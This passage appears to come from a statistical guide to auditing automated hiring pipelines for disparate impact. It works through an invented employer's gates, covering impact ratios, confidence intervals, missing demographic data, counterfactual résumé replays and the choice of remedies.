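If a vendor refuses, the auditor can still measure its gates as a block. In the example, suppose one vendor runs both the assessment and the recorded interview and shares nothing. The employer knows that 2,500 people from group A and 2,250 from group B entered the block, and that 300 and 219 passed both gates. The block's pass rates are 12% and 9.7%, a ratio of 0.81. The auditor can't tell which gate is responsible, but can still count the disparity in the total.

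### Calculate the ratios and split the gap

| Gate | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio | 95% interval | z | Share of logarithmic gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 0.86–0.94 | 5.0 | 24% |
| Online assessment | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 810 of 2,250 (36%) | 0.90 | 0.84–0.97 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Recorded interview | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 219 of 810 (27%) | 0.90 | 0.78–1.04 | 1.4 | 24% |
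| Final interview | 60 of 300 (20%) | 39 of 219 (17.8%) | 0.89 | 0.62–1.28 | 0.6 | 27% |
| Whole pipeline | 60 of 5,000 (1.2%) | 39 of 5,000 (0.78%) | 0.65 | 0.44–0.97 | 2.1 | 100% |

The system as a whole fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes it. Each stage contributes about a quarter of the gap, so no single stage is mainly responsible.

The logarithmic split counts only the final offer. Passing some gates has value of its own, for example if an assessment gives people a certificate they can use elsewhere. *Not All Transitions Are Equal* (Buis, 2017) presents a more general split, developed for stages of education, in which the effect on the final outcome is a weighted sum of the effects at each step. A step gets more weight if more people reach it, if its pass rate is closer to 50%, and if people gain more by passing. When an offer is the only outcome that counts, these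 weights attribute between 24% and 27% of the gap to each of the employer's gates, almost the same as the logarithmic split.

The auditor should judge the end-to-end disparity by the impact ratio, because a gap in percentage points can make it look trivial. The two groups' chances of an offer differ by only 0.42 points. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023) reports that guidelines from 2020 for the US Labor Department's contractor compliance office made action unlikely when selection rates differed by 2 points or less, but made a finding of discrimination very likely when the impact ratio was below 0.7. A long pipeline accepts so few people that its end-to-end gap will nearly always be under 2 points.

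### Separate withdrawals from rejections

The recorded interview stops 700 people from group A and 591 from group B, but some of them may never have taken it. If 100 people from group A and 130 from group B didn't complete the interview, the gate divides into two:

| Step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the interview | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 680 of 810 (84%) | 0.93 |
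| Passed, out of those who completed it | 300 of 900 (33.3%) | 219 of 680 (32.2%) | 0.97 |

The two ratios multiply to the original 0.90, and withdrawals account for about two-thirds of the gate's gap on a log scale. The difference in completion is statistically significant (z ≈ 3.8), although the gap for the whole gate was not. The employer should therefore find out why people abandon the interview before spending money on the scoring model.

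### Measure the uncertainty

If a people from group A succeed out of A who entered, and b from group B out of B, the standard error of the logarithm of the impact ratio is approximately

√(1/b − 1/B + 1/a − 1/A)

The standard error of the log ratio for the whole pipeline is √(1/39 − 1/5,000 + 1/60 − 1/5,000), or 0.205. The auditor calculates ln 0.65 ± 1.96 × 0.205 and converts the two results back to ratios, which gives an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* recommends working directly with the ratio for large samples and with its logarithm for small ones. This employer had many applicants but made only 99 offers, so the logarithmic method is the safer choice.

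The interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that the groups' chances differ. It includes 0.8, so the audit has not established that the true ratio is below the four-fifths line. The screen's gap, by contrast, is almost certainly both real and too small to bring the ratio below that line.

The squared standard errors add up along the pipeline, as the logarithms of the ratios do. The final interview contributes 27% of the gap but 82% of the summed squared standard errors, because so few people reach it. Its contribution to the gap could be nothing or more than the whole observed gap. An auditor who wants a more precise figure can stop at the gate before the final interview, where the cumulative ratio is 0.73, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.87.

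For this employer, a direct test finds that the difference between the two groups' success rates is statistically significant. Some analysts instead calculate a separate interval for each group's rate and check whether the two overlap. This common shortcut would miss the difference here, because the intervals do overlap (0.90% to 1.50% for group A and 0.54% to 1.02% for group B).

### Small groups and many tests

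A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. If the true pass rates at the final interview are 20% and 17.8%, a test on groups of 300 and 219 would detect the difference in only about one cohort in ten. To detect it in four cohorts out of five, the employer would need roughly 5,000 people from each group at that gate. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several significance tests and found them of limited value in small samples for this reason. The auditor should therefore report the interval and not describe the last two gates as fair.

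The problem is worse for smaller groups. If group C had 200 applicants and the same chances as group A, it would get 2.4 offers on average and none in about one cohort in eleven, so its end-to-end ratio would be unreliable. The auditor could still test the first gate, where a pass rate of 43% or less would differ significantly from group A's 50%. For later gates, the auditor can combine several cohorts, as long as the software and jobs have stayed similar, and use Fisher's exact test, which remains valid for small counts. New York City's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. That may be reasonable for a single annual report, but no one will ever examine the group if every audit leaves it out.

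More groups also mean more false alarms. Comparing five groups with group A at four gates takes 20 tests, and on average one would be significant by chance even if every gate were fair. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 20, to 0.25%, so the employer's assessment, with a p-value of 0.46%, would no longer be significant. Under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, the assessment would still be significant if the other 18 tests found nothing, because it would have the second-smallest p-value, which only has to be below 0.5%.

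The auditor should decide on the tests and thresholds before seeing the results. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, warn against "threshold-shopping", in which auditors adjust the thresholds until the results look acceptable. A sensible plan is to name the end-to-end comparison as the main test and use the tests at each gate to look for the source of any disparity.

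### Missing demographic data

Missing data can create a disparity or hide one if the employer collects group information at different times. For example, the employer may ask applicants for their group on a voluntary form, then record it for everyone who gets an offer. Suppose each group has 5,000 applicants, and 85% of group A and 70% of group B fill in the form. The auditor will see 60 offers for 4,250 known applicants in group A and 39 offers for 3,500 in group B. The ratio of group B's offer rate to group A's appears to be 0.79 when it is really 0.65. To avoid this, the auditor should use only the group information given at entry, and apply it at every gate. People who didn't answer then form a separate group with their own pass rates, which the auditor should publish too.

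Auditors can instead infer someone's group from their name, but the inference is sometimes wrong. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) would require auditors working under New York City's law to disclose how they collected demographic data and, if they inferred it, to justify the method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the city's rules also allow test data when demographic information is missing. Test applicants can show how a screen scores people, but they can't replace a real cohort because they don't withdraw, get tired or wait three weeks for an interview.

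Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used American census data to test how much missing demographic labels affect which of several methods an audit recommends for making a prediction model fairer. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%, partly because the reruns also drew different samples. An auditor should therefore check how much the results vary between reruns with the same labels before attributing a different result to missing data.

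### Adjust for quality

A stage ratio can mislead if earlier gates have left one group with stronger candidates, so the auditor should also compare people of similar quality. This requires a measure that the gates haven't affected. The invented employer gives every applicant a short work test on the day they apply, and the auditor uses it to divide the people who reach the assessment:

| Result on the work test | Group A passed the assessment | Group B passed the assessment | Ratio |
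|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 585 of 1,125 (52%) | 0.87 |
| Ordinary | 400 of 1,500 (27%) | 225 of 1,125 (20%) | 0.75 |
| Both | 1,000 of 2,500 (40%) | 810 of 2,250 (36%) | 0.90 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method, which epidemiologists use to average a ratio over several categories, gives a ratio of 0.83. The raw ratio of 0.90 understates how hard the assessment is on group B, because 50% of group B's candidates at this gate are strong, compared with 40% of group A's.

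The adjusted ratios no longer multiply to 0.65, so the auditor should report them beside the raw ones. Among people with the same work test result, the ratios still multiply to the overall ratio for those people, because that result stays the same from gate to gate.

*Applied and Filtered* also compared people within categories, such as salary band and sector. It used this method instead of regression partly because people without statistical training can understand it. But no statistical method could make up for its lack of data on skills and experience. The three tests below give stronger evidence about causes because the auditor changes something in the system and observes the result.

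### Replay a gate with altered signals

In a replay, the auditor changes the names and other signs of group membership on group B's 5,000 résumés to those of group A, then puts the résumés through the screen again. The screen originally passed 2,250 people from group B, 250 fewer than from group A. If 2,350 pass in the replay, the signs the auditor changed account for 100 of the 250. The other 150 could be due to a real difference in qualifications, or to a clue to group membership that the auditor didn't change.

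Replaying applications through a system takes little compute. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes a tool that scores each application twice, once as submitted and once with the protected characteristics and their known proxies set to the advantaged group's values. The tool flags any decision that changes. Auditing 10,000 applicants this way takes 20,000 scorings and requires no access to the inside of the model.

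The tool has not yet been tried on a deployed hiring system. It was tested on stand-in models trained on two public datasets, one of which uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. On that dataset, 8.0% of decisions changed, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that depended on the protected characteristics, so an employer looking for people to reconsider should separate the two groups.

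The paper reports that the size of the score change identifies altered decisions far better than group membership does (an AUC of 0.963 versus 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is weaker evidence than it seems because the paper defines an altered decision using the same two scores, so anyone who has scored each application twice already knows which decisions changed.

Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to only 0.449, because education and working hours, which the tool treats as legitimate factors, also differed between women and men. A replay can't determine whether a gap caused by such factors is fair.

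Auditors can also write new résumés instead of altering real ones. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models write 100 neutral résumés for each of five jobs. The models then produced nine versions of each, with different combinations of gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability. Some of the original candidates matched the job and others did not, so the test can also detect discrimination that a test of only qualified candidates would miss, where a system promotes unqualified people from a favoured group.

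Their example produced 86 passes, four results to investigate and no failures, but two parts of the design need changing before an employer relies on it. The first is the impact ratio. The method ranks each version only against other résumés of the same version, and every ranking has ten shortlist places, so all versions have the same selection rate by construction. If the software deducted the same number of points from every disabled candidate, their order would stay the same and the ratio would still be 1.00. Only the separate comparison of scores could reveal the penalty. To measure adverse impact, the auditor has to put the different versions in the same ranking.

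The other problem is with the check for whether the language model accidentally changed a candidate's qualifications. The check uses the difference between the scores of the original and altered résumés, which is also the measure of bias, so a large difference could mean either a biased ranking or a badly written résumé. A person, or a model unrelated to the ranking software, should compare the qualifications instead.

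The method's overall risk score can also hide a serious result. If all nine versions failed the impact-ratio test and passed everything else, the score would be 10%, which counts as low risk.

If the software can give different answers for the same résumé, an auditor should also resubmit some résumés unchanged. If 6% of decisions change when the name changes and 5% change when nothing does, most of the 6% is noise. Zhao and Wei note that equal treatment in a test with synthetic names does not establish that a score predicts anything useful, so software that passes may still choose poor employees.

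### Send some rejected candidates onward

Replays can't show whether a gate rejects people who would have done well. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) calls this a "selective labels" problem. The firm in the study had demographic data for every applicant but quality measures only for those it interviewed.

The employer can fill the gap by sending a random sample of rejected people to the next gate. In the example, the auditor picks 300 of the people from each group whom the screen rejected and sends them to the assessment, mixed in with everyone else. The assessment passes 60 from group A (20%) and 84 from group B (28%). Applying those rates to everyone the screen rejected gives these estimates:

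| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the screen and the assessment | 1,000 | 810 |
| Rejected by the screen, but would have passed the assessment | 500 | 770 |
| Share of capable applicants whom the screen let through | 67% | 51% |

If "capable" means able to pass the assessment, the screen's ratio among capable people is 0.77, much worse than its raw ratio of 0.90.

This test requires 600 extra assessments, about 13% more than usual, which an employer can easily afford if the assessment is online. It would cost much more at a later gate. Schumann, Lang and colleagues point out in *Making the Cut* (2019) that later stages of hiring reveal more about a candidate but are also more expensive. Interviewers' time is limited, so forwarded candidates may take places from others. Only about eight of the 600 extra candidates would be likely to get an offer, which is too few to compare the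 groups' final results.

The main weakness of this test is that it relies on the next gate to determine who is capable. The assessment in the example seems to underrate group B, so the screen could have rejected more than 770 capable people. The test also doesn't show why the screen rejected them. Finally, the assessor must not know who failed the screen, which is impossible if the software displays the old score.

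### Swap one gate

The third test replaces one gate for a randomly chosen half of the applicants and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. It is the only one of the three that measures what would happen to real applicants if the employer changed its system, including any effect on withdrawals and later gates.

Aka and colleagues sent some applicants for a junior software job straight to a recruiter and invited the others to micro1's AI interview first. The recruiters chose 35 finalists from each route, and the hiring managers didn't know which route a finalist had taken. Finalists from the AI route passed the final interview 20 percentage points more often, counting the six of the 70 who missed it as failures. The standard error was 11.8 points, so chance could explain the difference. The experiment started with tens of thousands of applicants, but this comparison included only the 70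 finalists.

The experiment with the interview reports kept the candidates the same and varied only what recruiters saw. An auditor can test a new gate both by having applicants face it and by applying it to a fixed pool. If the impact ratio changes in the first test but not the second, the gate is probably changing who withdraws.

The invented employer could try a new résumé screen on half of each group. If the new screen passes 49% of group B instead of 45%, and still passes half of group A, the improvement is statistically significant at that gate (z ≈ 2.8). But the auditor could not detect the effect on offers, because each half of the experiment has only about 30 offers for group A and 20 for group B. The end-to-end ratio would have to more than double for the change to be detectable. The employer would need to repeat the experiment over many cohorts, or accept the result at the gate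 as the best available evidence.

A swap also tests only the replacement that the employer has. If the new screen is no better, the old one may still be at fault. The two halves need separate shortlists too, because otherwise candidates from both halves compete for the same places.

### Choose where to intervene

The table shows what each remedy would do for the invented employer if all the other pass rates stayed the same.

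| Remedy | Offers to group B | End-to-end ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 39 | 0.65 |
| Equalise the résumé screen (the earliest gate) | 43 | 0.72 |
| Equalise the final interview (the largest contributor) | 44 | 0.73 |
| Equalise the screen and the assessment | 48 | 0.80 |
| Divide the existing 99 offers equally at the end | 49 or 50 | about 1.00 |

Correcting the earliest gate helps the most people, because another 250 applicants from group B reach the assessment. The employer has to pay for those 250 assessments and about 90 more recorded interviews. Only four more people get an offer, possibly fewer if the extra candidates do less well at the later gates.

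When one gate is clearly worse than the rest, correcting it is the most effective single repair. Here the final interview ranks worst by a very small margin, and its interval runs from 0.62 to 1.28. The employer could retrain its managers to solve a problem that doesn't exist, without helping the people whom the screen wrongly rejected.

Correcting the final result closes the whole gap immediately, but the employer would have to pass about 23% of group B's finalists and 17% of group A's. Both faulty software gates would stay in place, and some group A finalists would lose offers because of errors made before the interview. In the United States, an employer that does this by using different test cut-offs for different races or sexes also breaks the law.

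There is evidence that corrections of this type can make a system worse for everyone. One method in Tomar's study sets a different cut-off for each group so that a finished model makes errors at the same rates in all of them. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives equal weight to both outcomes, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The groups became more equal mainly because the model got worse for all of them. These were census predictions, and the method equalised error rates instead of offers, so the losses in hiring could be quite different. An employer should still check whether a smaller gap means that one group is doing better or another is doing worse.

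This employer should repair the screen first and then the assessment. Both gaps are statistically significant, replays can help find their causes, and repairing both would bring the ratio to about 0.80. The employer should then follow a new cohort from the beginning, because the repairs will change who reaches the later gates.

The employer can change a cut-off itself, but only the vendor can change the model. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore recommend contracts that specify who has to fix a bias, how quickly and at whose expense. They also recommend that employers reconsider past candidates after finding a bias. The employer still has the résumés of the 2,750 people from group B whom the screen rejected, so it can run them through the repaired screen and invite those who pass to apply for its next vacancies.
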